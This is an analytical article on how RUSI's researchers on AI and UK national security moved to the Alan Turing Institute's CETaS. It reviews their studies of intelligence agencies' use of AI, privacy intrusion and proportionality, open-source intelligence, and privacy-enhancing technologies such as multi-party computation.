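# RUSI's researchers on AI and national security and their move to the Alan Turing Institute's CETaS

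## The two institutions and the researchers who moved

Between 2019 and 2022, a few researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, studied how Britain's intelligence agencies might use artificial intelligence and what rules should apply. Two of them, Alexander Babuta and Ardi Janjeva, later moved to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for research on AI and data science. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre within the Turing, opened in June 2022 and took up many of the same questions.

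Researchers at both institutions have repeatedly asked whether software intrudes on people's privacy when it sorts through their data, or whether the intrusion starts only when a human being looks. Intelligence agencies hold large datasets, mostly about people of no interest to them, and no team of analysts could read them all. Software can sort through the data and pass a small fraction to a person. If the sorting itself intrudes on the privacy of everyone in the dataset, an agency has to justify it. In *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), the study that brought together RUSI's work on the subject, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva found that experts disagree on the answer.

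### The institutions and the law

RUSI dates from 1831 and calls itself the world's oldest defence and security think tank. It is a registered charity with offices on Whitehall, among the government departments whose policies it studies. Its income comes from members' subscriptions, research, publications and conferences, and RUSI says this mix keeps it politically independent. The government can still fund its research, as it did for the 2020 study.

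The Turing is much younger than RUSI and closer to the state. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) and a public funding body, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, created it in 2015 as a national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit two years later on the government's recommendation, according to its own profile on The Conversation, *Alan Turing Institute*. Its headquarters are in the British Library. It receives public money through the same research council, and UKRI's *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced* lists defence and security among the areas a new government grant would support, along with health and the environment.

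Security has since become more central to the institute's purpose. In July 2025 the then technology secretary wrote to the chair of the Turing's trustees proposing to shift the institute's focus to national security, defence and sovereign capability, as Baroness Lloyd of Effra explained in a ministerial answer that November, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). In a recruitment notice of July 2026, the Alan Turing Institute described its job as developing trusted AI for "sovereign capability and national resilience", and still listed climate among its fields. When the RUSI researchers joined, it was a general data science institute with a defence and security programme among its other work.

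CETaS developed within that programme. It publishes research reports and shorter analysis for people who make security policy, and in April 2026 the Alan Turing Institute (2026) placed it in what it now calls its Defence and National Security Grand Challenge. In another recruitment notice, from summer 2026, the Institute describes a team of researchers, technologists, former policymakers and practitioners, with expertise ranging from cybersecurity to criminology and law. They advise the national security community on using AI effectively and responsibly, assess threats such as AI-enabled disinformation, and work on policy, which includes studying public attitudes and advising on changes to legislation. A new research associate must be eligible for Security Check clearance, a level of government vetting. Some posts in the wider defence programme need higher clearance, and the Turing's partners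 can restrict eligibility for those posts by nationality, place of birth or foreign connections. Vetting presumably makes it easier for officials to talk to the researchers, but it also narrows the range of people who can do the research.

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, commissioned RUSI's 2020 study. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs how the intelligence agencies intercept, acquire and keep data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees how they use those powers.

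### Alexander Babuta: from RUSI to the Turing by way of government

Babuta took a first degree in linguistics and a master's in crime science, both at University College London. His master's dissertation was on data science methods for assessing the risk to missing children, which is a police task, and he went on to a doctorate on data-driven ways of assessing the risk of violence. Much of his early work was therefore about police forces and the software they use to score people. He began working on intelligence agencies at RUSI, where he was a research fellow in national security studies.

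His RUSI commentary from February 2019, *A New Generation of Intelligence*, is the earliest dated piece in the story. It reports on an event at the institute on 21 January, where Paul Killworth, then GCHQ's Deputy Director for Strategic Policy, spoke on the record about AI to an invited audience. Killworth argued that "either we adapt to start using new techniques, or we become irrelevant". GCHQ was collecting more data than its analysts could process, and Killworth did not believe the agency could keep defending British computer networks without more AI.

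Killworth also explained why GCHQ should discuss this in public. After Edward Snowden, an American contractor, leaked details of its surveillance in 2013, the agency learned that it had to talk to academics, technologists and campaign groups about new methods. Without debate there would be no trust, he argued, and the agency would eventually lose its legal powers. Lord Evans, a former head of the domestic security service MI5, made a similar point at the same event about political and public consent. This reasoning gives the agency a use for outside researchers who can study its methods and publish their findings.

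In the commentary, Babuta largely accepted the case for adoption. He called it an "obligation to innovate", since the agencies have a duty to protect the public and refusing to use better tools could look like a failure of that duty. He also pointed out that the Investigatory Powers Act contains no restrictions or safeguards specific to AI. On privacy, he argued that AI could reduce intrusion by cutting the amount of personal data that human analysts have to review, which is one side of a debate he and his colleagues later worked on. His argument holds only if processing by a machine is less intrusive than review by a person, and he did not argue for that premise.

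Babuta then became lead researcher on the project that GCHQ sponsored at RUSI in 2019/20. He left RUSI in February 2021, according to its staff profile, *Alexander Babuta*. He next worked for the government as AI Futures Lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised ministers on the governance of data and AI, before moving to the Turing.

None of Babuta's biographies gives a date for that second move. Hughes, Carter and colleagues' *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a CETaS report that Babuta co-wrote, provides the best evidence. Its list of earlier work includes a December 2022 CETaS research report by Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Babuta on how intelligence analysts come to trust machine learning systems, so he was writing for the centre within six months of its launch. This does not prove that he was employed there, because CETaS also publishes work by visiting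 fellows, including Carter. But Babuta most likely joined the Turing between early 2021 and the end of 2022.

His first known title there was Theme Lead for National Security and Technology Policy, within the defence and security programme, according to DGI's *Alexander Babuta*, a speaker biography on the website of a London conference on geospatial intelligence. The page carries the dates of the February 2026 conference, but the biography must be older, because it describes his doctorate as unfinished and he had completed it by April 2024. It therefore doesn't show that he still held the post in 2026.

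By April 2024 he held two more senior posts, Director of CETaS and Director of National Security and Policy at the Turing, according to the author notes in the report by Hughes and colleagues. Internet Policy Review's author page, *Alexander Babuta*, also gives the second title but is undated, so April 2024 is the latest date that can confidently be given for his position.

None of the biographies describes Babuta as the founder of CETaS or gives the date he became its director. He was directing it less than two years after it opened and had led RUSI's main project on the same subject, so he may have designed the centre. He may also have taken over something that others at the Turing had already planned.

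### Ardi Janjeva and Marion Oswald

Janjeva studied philosophy, politics and economics at King's College London and then social and public policy at the London School of Economics, where he wrote a dissertation comparing how British governments explained the riots of 1981 and 2011. Before joining RUSI, he researched violent crime in the London borough of Hackney for Civitas, another think tank, and drafted statements for United Nations meetings at the Next Century Foundation, which works on peacekeeping in the Middle East.

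Ardi Janjeva was a research analyst when the GCHQ study came out in April 2020, and the most junior of its three authors. AI was then one of several subjects he worked on, along with counterfeiting, intellectual property crime and online fraud. He rose to research fellow in organised crime and policing, according to his RUSI profile, which now lists him as a former fellow. His interests there included the use of big data and machine learning in criminal justice, and the law on new policing technology.

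In a later biography, the Alan Turing Institute says that Janjeva "formally established" RUSI's research programme on technology and national security as a research fellow. If the wording is exact, the programme did not formally exist when he, Babuta and Oswald wrote the 2020 study, because he was not yet a fellow. RUSI would then have had a project, commissioned by one agency and led by Babuta, before Janjeva set up a lasting programme. Babuta may well have left by then, though the biography does not give the year.

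Janjeva joined the Turing in July 2022, a month after CETaS launched, but he had already written for the centre. The same biography credits him with two RUSI reports produced "in collaboration with CETaS". One was on open-source intelligence, which is intelligence from publicly available information, and the other was on technologies that allow data to be analysed while limiting what the analyst can see of it. He became a senior research associate at CETaS. His listed interests there, which also appear in an undated profile by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, include "intelligence tradecraft and investigatory powers". They no longer include organised crime, which had been in his job title at RUSI.

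Unlike the other two authors of the 2020 study, Marion Oswald was never a full member of RUSI's staff. She was a legal academic at Northumbria University, a non-practising solicitor and an associate fellow at RUSI. She also chaired the data ethics committee for West Midlands Police and its elected commissioner, and sat on the National Statistician's data ethics committee. Her experience was therefore with oversight bodies outside the intelligence world, where a panel can question a police force about a particular algorithm. Oswald later worked at the Turing as well, but it is unclear when she started or what post she held, so her case adds little to the chronology.

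### The launch of CETaS

The technology industry's trade association, techUK, announced the new centre on 8 June 2022 in *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security*. The centre's stated mission was to "inform UK security policy through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology issues", which is much broader than AI in the intelligence agencies. One of its first two publications, an analysis of disinformation as a weapon in Russia's war in Ukraine, had little to do with RUSI's earlier work.

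The other was a paper on open-source intelligence that CETaS published jointly with RUSI. Janjeva wrote it with Alexander Harris and Joe Byrne, and RUSI's *Open-Source Intelligence* dates it to 7 June, the day before techUK's announcement. Harris was a research associate in the Turing's defence and security programme and also had a profile on RUSI's website (*Alexander Harris*). Work on the paper must have begun well before the centre became public, when Janjeva still worked for RUSI.

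George Balston, a more senior figure, connected the two institutions in the same period. He was deputy director of the Turing's defence and security programme and an associate fellow of RUSI, and he led a joint RUSI-Turing project on privacy-enhancing technologies, according to RUSI's *George Balston*. He had joined the Turing from government, where he was a data scientist and technical lead. People like Balston and Harris could pass ideas between the institutions without changing jobs, so the two already had a working relationship when Janjeva moved in July 2022.

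In the same announcement, Paul Killworth, the government's Deputy Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, called the centre "an innovative approach" that would help the UK keep a leading voice in international security. He had spoken at RUSI for GCHQ three years earlier. In October 2019, he and Jo Cavan had set out GCHQ's position in a contribution to about:intel's online discussion *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, arguing that the agency's use of AI had to be ethical and subject to effective oversight.

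Killworth's two appearances are good evidence that the government was still interested in outside research on AI and security after the RUSI project ended, but weaker evidence about CETaS itself. An official who wants public debate about the agencies' use of AI has good reason to welcome a research centre that will host it, and the quotation does not show that Killworth helped create or fund the centre. Nor is it an independent judgement of the centre's work, which had barely begun.

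GCHQ commissioned the 2020 study from RUSI and later the 2024 report by Hughes and colleagues from CETaS. The 2024 report was also done for the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for the government, and GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, co-signed the foreword. Babuta was an author on both. A good deal of continuity between the two institutions could arise from the same agency putting related questions to people it already knew.

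The biographies show where each researcher worked, and in most cases when, but they don't explain any of the moves or mention an agreement to transfer staff or a programme from RUSI to the Turing. Babuta's record fits poorly with such an agreement, because he spent time in government before joining the Turing. Janjeva's fits better, since he joined CETaS within weeks of publishing a paper with it, but it is also very ordinary for a new centre to hire someone it has just worked with.

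## The 2020 RUSI study of AI in the intelligence agencies

In February 2020, two months before the intelligence study, RUSI published Babuta and Oswald's *Data Analytics and Algorithms in Policing in England and Wales*. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, where Babuta later worked, had commissioned the paper for a review of bias in algorithms. Babuta and Oswald consulted 69 people, including senior officers, officials, lawyers and campaigners. Many in law enforcement were worried that the police had no official national guidance on using algorithms. Babuta and Oswald advised against writing separate rules for each technology and recommended a standard process, in which a force tests an algorithm under working conditions and checks the project against the law and ethical standards. The paper did not cover covert surveillance. In their April study of the intelligence agencies, which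 specialise in such surveillance, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva recommended much the same process.

### A commissioned study with confidential sources

GCHQ wanted an independent evidence base for future policy on AI. Babuta and colleagues reviewed published research and consulted people from the intelligence agencies, other government departments, the police, the armed forces, companies, universities and civil society. Most of their material came from confidential interviews and focus groups within the national security community, so they could not always give a source for a finding. They don't say how many people took part, although Babuta and Oswald had given that number in the policing paper.

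The researchers also omitted or "sanitised" some sensitive content in consultation with the project's partners, and they state that these changes did not influence the findings. When RUSI announced the project, it said more broadly that funders in no way influence its findings and recommendations. Both statements may well be true, but readers can't check them because they can't see what the researchers removed, who asked for the changes, or how widely the interviewees disagreed. City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats* reported that the researchers had access to top-secret intelligence. If so, they were better informed than most outsiders, but their work is also harder to check.

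This matters more for the claims about what AI could do for the agencies, which depend more on the interviews. The legal analysis and the case against predicting terrorism rest largely on judgments, statutes and published research that anyone can read. Some conclusions do not suit the sponsor: the researchers identified a weakness in how the agencies authorise analysis and advised against a use of AI that had official support. But they also warned against "excessive layers of oversight", which an intelligence agency would welcome, and a reader might reasonably want to know who told them that oversight risked becoming excessive.

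### What the agencies could do with AI

The researchers found three broad uses for AI, of which office work was the most immediate. Software could help with personnel, logistics and accounts, as it already did in large companies. It could also help check the agencies' conduct. The German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung had proposed a "hidden pattern detector" that would search database logs for signs of improper use by staff, giving overseers more time for difficult technical questions.

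In cyber security, the main attraction of AI was speed. Traditional antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, so it can miss new ones. A system that has learned what normal traffic looks like on a network can flag unusual activity and respond at once, even when a member of staff is responsible. Software could also keep checking users' identities after they log in by analysing how they use a mouse or write sentences. Some support for these claims came from Darktrace, a company that sells AI cyber defences.

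The third use was intelligence analysis. Software could transcribe and translate intercepted speech, identify speakers, match faces in video and pick out the important moments in long recordings. It could also sort bulk data. In 2016 David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, described how GCHQ did this. The agency chose communications links likely to carry useful material, discarded the least promising traffic and ran queries on the rest. Analysts then opened only some of the results. AI could make this filtering more accurate and find connections between datasets. Finally, an agency could use AI for behavioural analytics, which means drawing conclusions about one person's behaviour or predicting it.

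### Hostile AI and the study's forecasts

Babuta and colleagues argued that hostile uses of AI gave the agencies another reason to adopt it. They expected malware that keeps changing its form to avoid detection, fraudulent messages tailored automatically to each victim, and deepfakes designed to sway elections. They thought the most capable hostile states had probably already built offensive AI tools or were building them, and that physical attacks, for instance with drones or self-driving cars, were a less immediate danger. Babuta told the Financial Times that it was "safe to assume" hostile actors would use AI against Britain (RUSI, *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats*, 2020).

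The RUSI researchers were right about the direction of the cyber threat. As of late 2026, AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks on their own. On 5 December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, warned of "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead", according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

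Their view of AI's general progress is now out of date. In 2020 they classed all existing AI as narrow, meaning that developers had trained each system for one well-defined task. They reported wide agreement that general AI, with the reasoning and adaptability of a human brain, was "many decades away", if it was possible at all. One of their examples of rapid progress was GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could write coherent paragraphs. The leading models of late 2026 write software, translate, interpret images and prove famous mathematical conjectures. People can still argue about whether this is general AI, but it is no longer narrow. The study's legal arguments do not depend on the forecast, but its judgements about which tasks AI can't do are more likely to be out of date, and each needs checking against newer systems.

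### The case against predicting terrorists

One of those judgements went against official thinking at the time. After the terrorist attacks in London and Manchester in 2017, MI5 and counterterrorism police proposed a "step change" in their use of data. They wanted to detect worrying activity by people they had already investigated and by people they had never heard of. In 2019, Anderson reviewed their progress and concluded that behavioural analytics was "here to stay".

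Babuta and colleagues acknowledged that, since the 1950s, researchers in many fields have found that statistical forecasts usually beat the unstructured judgement of experts. But an accuracy rate describes a whole group, and it can mislead when an official has to decide about one member of it. Methods that leave some room for professional judgement have assessed the risk of violence better than statistics alone. Babuta and colleagues also cited a large collaboration that applied machine learning to rich data on people's lives to predict how those lives would turn out. Its best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model.

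Terrorism is especially hard to model. Attacks are rare, so a model has far fewer past cases to learn from than it would for other violent crime. The attackers also differ widely in their backgrounds, behaviour and motives, and in what finally led them to violence, so there is no consistent profile for the software to find. A statistical model also gives weight to whatever mattered across past cases, and may miss a detail that an experienced analyst would see as decisive in the current one.

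The rarity of attackers causes a further problem, which the study does not spell out. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are planning attacks, and that a tool correctly identifies 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flags will be a real threat. Better software reduces false alarms, but the tool would have to be extraordinarily accurate for most of its alarms to be genuine.

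Babuta and colleagues concluded that trying to predict individual behaviour was "neither feasible nor desirable". They recommended augmented intelligence, in which software gathers information from several sources and flags important items, and a human analyst decides what they mean. Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police, had already argued for this approach in a lecture at RUSI that February. The study also quotes at length from an article by staff at Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and had a commercial interest in presenting it as an aid to human judgement.

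Flagging and predicting are harder to separate than the recommendation implies. To flag an item, software has to rank it above others, and that ranking is a kind of prediction about what will matter. Babuta and colleagues recognised that useful context might never reach the analyst. They also worried that analysts would defer to the software until the decision was in effect automated. They wanted designers to show margins of error in a way non-specialists could understand, and analysts to treat the output as one source among several. These measures should stop people from trusting flagged items too much, but they do less about the items the software leaves out.

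### Does machine analysis intrude on privacy?

Babuta and his co-authors restated his 2019 argument that AI could reduce intrusion by leaving analysts less personal data to read. They added that more precise searches could draw fewer bystanders into an investigation. The government took a related position in the High Court in 2019, when the campaign group Liberty challenged the agencies' bulk powers. Both sides accepted that obtaining and keeping data interfered with privacy, but the government's lawyers argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until someone selected the data for examination. Liberty's lawyers called this view "dangerous and artificial".

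The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing personal data intrudes on privacy whether a person or a program does it. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that keeping such data can infringe a person's rights. Anderson observed that the court was readier than English judges to apply the right to private life when an agency merely stored or filtered material, with no human involved. Ronja Kniep, a critic of the agencies' secrecy about AI, argued that if automatic collection already violates privacy, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a keyword search must do so even more.

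Babuta and colleagues also warned that a faulty analysis could lead an agency to investigate the wrong person, so a small intrusion by a machine could cause a larger one by people. They added that several systems working together might intrude much more than any of them would alone, which they called "cumulative intrusion risk". They borrowed a comparison with environmental damage, where the harm from each source may be hard to detect but the total is serious.

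Whether AI reduces intrusion depends on what would happen without it. If analysts would otherwise read all the material, software that shows them a tenth of it protects the privacy of many people. But most of the agencies' data would have stayed unread, and AI opens it to analysis for the first time. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* notes that AI could let agencies process material previously beyond their capacity. This seriously weakens the claim that AI reduces intrusion.

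The two sides also seem to have different harms in mind. If privacy only protects people from others learning their secrets, an unread record does little damage, but if it also protects them from the power the state gains by sorting them into suspects and non-suspects, the damage can happen before anyone opens a file. Babuta and colleagues did not decide between these positions. They drew the narrower conclusion that agencies should not assume automated processing is less intrusive, and should consider what might happen to people as a result.

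### A worked example: new software for old data

To weigh the intrusion, Babuta and colleagues point to a four-stage test of proportionality from the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). In 2009 the Treasury had restricted the Iranian bank's access to British financial markets because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. A majority of the judges struck the measure down as disproportionate. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013), the best-known account of the test comes from Lord Reed, who dissented. Judges still use his version, for example in a later sanctions case, *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport* (vLex).

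Suppose an agency holds records of who contacted whom, covering ten million people. A minister and an independent judicial commissioner approved the warrant for them. Until now, analysts have used the records to look up the contacts of known suspects. The agency then acquires an AI tool that searches all the records for groups whose pattern of contacts resembles that of a known foreign spy network, and the tool flags 500 people.

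Under the first part of the test, the objective must be important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Catching foreign spies almost certainly is, and using AI to do it does not change that.

Next, the measure must be rationally connected to the objective, which depends on whether the tool works. If people with innocent jobs or large families produce the same pattern as spies, the tool does little to help catch spies. The agency therefore needs evidence of how the tool performs on real data, which is why RUSI's researchers put so much weight on testing in operational conditions.

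The agency must then ask whether it could use a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the objective. It might trace a known spy's contacts, for example, or run the tool on only one region's records. Sometimes it will have no lead to start from. In the Liberty case, a court accepted that some kinds of pattern analysis could not practicably be done without large datasets about people.

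Finally, the agency has to strike a fair balance between individual rights and the interests of the community. Whether a tool passes this test could depend on whether intrusion begins with the processing itself or only when a person looks. If the processing intrudes, the agency must weigh the privacy of all ten million people, not only the 500 whose records its analysts will open.

The minister and the commissioner may never have considered any of this. They approved collecting the records when analysts were looking up known suspects, and the tool came later. Babuta and colleagues identified a general weakness in the existing authorisation processes, which concentrate on collecting data and give less attention to later analysis. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel (TAP) had made a similar point in 2018, that the intrusion from holding data is "not a fixed impact" and varies with what other data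 an agency can combine with it.

The agencies did have some controls on the use of data after collection. GCHQ analysts had to explain in writing why each query of bulk data was necessary and proportionate, and IPCO found their explanations adequate. This procedure suits an analyst asking about a particular suspect. In the example, the software processes ten million people's records before anyone has a reason to ask about most of them, and a single explanation would have to cover them all.

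Babuta and colleagues argued that agencies should reassess necessity and proportionality internally whenever they apply AI to data they already hold. This would close much of the gap, but it leaves the first judgement to the organisation that wants to use the tool. The TAP later gave more detailed advice. Its *Proportionality Guidelines* (2022) set out factors that affect intrusion in both collection and analysis. Its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which builds on a framework that CETaS published in 2023, lists questions for each stage of a model's life, such as whether the tool is a minor improvement or a "step change in scale". The aid is voluntary, and IPCO (2025) has stressed that it does not replace the legal test.

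An agency that deletes a dataset but keeps a model trained on it may also still hold some of the information. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct part of a model's training data, or work out whether a particular person was in it. Legal scholars disagreed about whether a model open to such attacks counts as personal data. Babuta and colleagues thought the attacks less likely in an agency's secure environment. That lowers the risk of a leak, but the agency may still be keeping information it was supposed to delete.

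### Guidance and oversight

The study's annex lists 19 examples of guidance on AI ethics from government departments, companies and international bodies, but few gave analysts or developers practical instructions. Babuta and colleagues recommended guidance specific to national security that would set out standard ways to test each system and assess its risks throughout its use, without prescribing rules for particular missions. They suggested starting from Algocare, a set of questions for police forces that Oswald had helped to develop and national police leaders had adopted.

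The researchers also wanted agencies to check for discrimination at every stage of a project, recruit more varied development teams and make senior managers accountable for the systems they approve. They warned that without clear rules, individual staff could end up deciding what was ethical and taking the blame for mistakes.

The researchers proposed keeping the existing oversight regime and strengthening IPCO. They said IPCO needed enough technical expertise to examine AI systems, and could bring outside experts together to discuss them in confidence. IPCO's 2019 reprimand of MI5 for handling personal data unlawfully had shown why this mattered, though a few months later it praised the agency's efforts to put things right. The researchers also wanted the agencies to hear from civil society groups when making internal policy. They did not propose requiring an independent body to approve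 a new AI tool before an agency used it on existing data, although their analysis of the gap gives the idea some support.

### GCHQ's use of the study

GCHQ published its own paper on AI ethics, *Pioneering a New National Security*, on 25 February 2021. In it, the agency says it takes the RUSI study's findings into account when designing and using AI. In *Cited in GCHQ report 'Pioneering a New National Security'*, Oswald's university, Northumbria, counts this as evidence that the research influenced policy.

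GCHQ's clearest borrowing from the RUSI study is the idea of augmented intelligence, for which it cites the study. It says that software will flag material about individuals for an analyst to review, without triggering any action automatically. It makes an exception for cyber defence, where a system may have to block an attack before anyone can approve the decision. GCHQ repeats arguments from both sides on machine intrusion, including the concern about cumulative intrusion, and does not choose between them.

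GCHQ also says it assesses necessity and proportionality when it uses operational data to train or test AI, and again when it applies the software to operational datasets. IPCO can audit these assessments. Babuta and colleagues had recommended something very similar for the gap between collection and analysis. But GCHQ describes such assessments as already "integral" to its work, so the study may have recorded an existing practice, or encouraged the agency to describe it publicly, without changing what its staff did.

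Outsiders still cannot easily tell how well these assessments work. In November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves "serious gaps" in the regulation of AI. Its researchers had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn partly from other countries, so their account of what British agencies do is also uncertain.

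For its 2021 paper, GCHQ took its general approach to AI ethics from guidance that the Turing had published in 2019, and used the RUSI study for questions specific to national security. GCHQ had supported the Turing's creation and was already one of its strategic partners more than a year before CETaS opened.

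## The joint studies of 2022 and relations between the institutions since

RUSI and the Turing carried out two joint studies in 2022, one on open-source intelligence and one on privacy-enhancing technologies. Both cover methods that might be less intrusive than covert collection, although privacy is only a minor theme of the open-source intelligence study.

### Open-source intelligence

CETaS and RUSI's Technology and National Security programme were partners in the first study, *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022). It defined publicly available information as anything the general public can get with limited technical and financial resources and without joining a particular organisation. This information becomes open-source intelligence when someone uses it to answer a specific investigative question. A public post showing tanks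 on a railway wagon counts as publicly available, but a social media page that only logged-in users can see does not. A police force or intelligence agency needs legal authority to look at such a page, though a private citizen doesn't.

RUSI both studies and practises open-source intelligence. Byrne worked in its investigation team. The study describes how RUSI's Project Sandstone combined company registers, ship-tracking data and satellite images to expose British front companies whose ships were breaking sanctions on North Korea.

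Janjeva and colleagues found five reasons why public information had become more important to the agencies. One was the rapid growth of data, which made it harder for anyone to hide but also harder for analysts to find what mattered. Another was that investigators outside government were reaching conclusions that once only officials could reach. In 2018, for example, BBC Africa Eye identified the soldiers who had killed two women and two children in Cameroon, and established where and when the killings took place, after the government had dismissed a video of them as fake. A third was that public information was getting cheaper to collect while secret information was getting more expensive.

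The remaining two reasons concern combining public and secret information. Investigators can use public sources to form an initial outline that secret sources then fill in, or to confirm what a secret source has reported. Governments can also publish open evidence for a claim they know to be true from secret intelligence, which Janjeva and colleagues call "parallel evidencing". Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, public satellite pictures showed troops massing at the border, but secret intelligence was still needed to tell whether Moscow meant to attack or only to gain leverage in negotiations.

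They grouped the obstacles under three headings: tradecraft, culture, and resources and partnerships. Over decades the agencies had developed ways of testing what a human source told them, but an analyst who found something online often had to check it alone. A "secret" stamp gave a document extra weight in meetings, even though it often reflects the sensitivity of the source more than the value of the information. Many analysts had limited access to the open internet at work. One academic compared them to a weather forecaster with the latest models and no view of the rain outside. Departments lacked specialist buyers who could tell similar data products apart, and civil society groups that helped the government rarely got anything back. Those groups also risked their reputation for neutrality if people saw them working closely with intelligence agencies.

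Some commentators, mostly abroad, had proposed a central agency for open-source intelligence. Janjeva and colleagues advised against one, at least for now, because it might isolate open-source work further. They recommended a shared government platform for open-source material, a general training course for staff across departments, and joint bids for funding. They said new money should go mainly to departments that were not already paying for secret work. They also wanted the Foreign Office and Defence Intelligence to publish regular open-source briefings, and the Home Office and national police leaders to explain when collecting public information requires legal authority.

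On AI, they followed the 2020 study in leaving the final judgement to human analysts. They thought a tool that could take in the latest news, isolate contradictions and write a substantive answer was "some way off". Language models now do this routinely, so the argument for keeping human analysts has to rest on reliability and responsibility rather than ability.

### The evidence from 34 participants

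Readers can check this study more easily than the 2020 one. Janjeva and colleagues held remote interviews and focus groups with 34 people between January and March 2022, and gave each interviewee a code showing their sector. They chose people for what they knew (purposive sampling). Most participants were existing contacts of the two institutions, and the researchers found others through their reading or through participants' suggestions (snowball sampling).

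Interviews like these are good for finding out what goes wrong inside organisations and why. When police officers, officials and academics describe the same obstacle, it probably exists. But the interviews can't show how common it is, and people who work with open sources are likely to think that others undervalue their work. The footnotes cite nine interviewees from government and only three from civil society. RUSI also had some interest in concluding that the field deserved more investment, because it had its own open-source team.

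One government interviewee in the study suggested that open-source work might get as little as 1% of the funding of classified sources while supplying between 35% and 90% of intelligence, a range too wide to be much use as an estimate. Janjeva and colleagues said departments needed a clearer picture of what each type of intelligence contributed, but they could not provide one themselves, because the study was unclassified and they could not examine the agencies' current operations in depth.

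The study discusses the war in Ukraine throughout, but every interview dated in its footnotes took place before the invasion, the last on 2 February. Most of its evidence about Ukraine comes from speeches, news reports and social media. That evidence shows that governments released an unusual amount of intelligence, but not how much difference the releases made.

Janjeva and colleagues also wrote that if an agency can find information through a public search engine, it has a legal duty to do that instead of using a more intrusive covert method. They attributed this claim to an interview with one academic, though it fits the third part of the proportionality test, which concerns less intrusive measures. The two methods are harder to compare when, instead of a single search, software gathers thousands of public posts about one person and infers their health or politics from them all. The researchers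 accepted that analysing public data can interfere with privacy if it reveals sensitive information, but did not return to the 2020 warning about cumulative intrusion.

### Privacy-enhancing technologies

The second study, *Implications of Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies for UK Surveillance Policy*, by Balston, Oswald, Harris and Janjeva, came out in July 2022, the month Janjeva moved to the Turing. It covers how the agencies might use tools that hide some of the data from the analyst. RUSI had described the work as a joint project, but the Turing published it under its own name.

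One of these tools is multi-party computation. The British government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* defines it as a set of cryptographic protocols that let several parties process data together without disclosing what each holds. Suppose an agency wants to know how much the customers of three banks have paid in total to a suspected front company. The banks' figures are £4,000, £7,000 and £9,000, but no bank is willing to reveal its own.

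Each bank splits its figure, in thousands, into three random pieces that add up to it. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other banks. The first bank might split 4 into 10, −9 and 3, the second might split 7 into −2, 5 and 4, and the third might split 9 into 6, 8 and −5. Each bank then adds up the three pieces it holds:

| | From bank 1 | From bank 2 | From bank 3 | Sum it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
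| Bank 1 holds | 10 | −2 | 6 | 14 |
| Bank 2 holds | −9 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Bank 3 holds | 3 | 4 | −5 | 2 |

The sums come to 20, so the agency learns that the company received £20,000, but not how much came through each bank. Real systems use arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers, so that nobody can learn anything about the original figure from a single piece. The protection fails if two banks work together, because they can subtract their own figures from the total to find the third bank's.

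Balston and colleagues saw three main uses for such technologies in intelligence work. Agencies could use them to request information from outside organisations (as in the example), to protect data used in machine learning, and to share data that is not part of a live operation. The technologies might make intelligence work less intrusive, but an agency had to be clear in each case about why it was using one, because the legal considerations depended on the reason.

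The reason matters in this example because multi-party computation greatly reduces the intrusion on the banks' customers if the agency would otherwise have obtained all their payment records. If the agency would not otherwise have sought the records, the technology has made a new search possible. Whether that search intrudes on customers whose records nobody at the agency sees is not a question about cryptography.

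Balston and colleagues also warned against using these tools before the people involved trusted them, and wanted organisations to keep enough knowledge and control of the analysis to be accountable for it. Hiding the data also makes mistakes in it hard to find. If one bank has confused the suspected company with another of the same name, the agency will get a wrong total and won't have the records it needs to spot the error.

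The researchers consulted the intelligence agencies, IPCO and academic experts. This was a sensible group for finding out what the agencies wanted and what their overseer might accept. The researchers did not consult the companies that hold most of the data, although they concluded that success would depend heavily on those companies' cooperation. The technology has since reached practical trials outside intelligence. The Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that allowed NHS England's disease registry and the US National Cancer Institute to study very rare childhood tumours.

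### Separate programmes after 2022

The partnership depended on a few people with ties to both institutions, such as Balston, Harris and Janjeva. RUSI's page on its current work in the field, *Technology, Security and Intelligence*, lists neither Balston nor Harris among its fellows. It does list Marion Oswald as a senior associate fellow, and Computer Weekly describes her as a senior visiting fellow at CETaS, so she still has ties to both.

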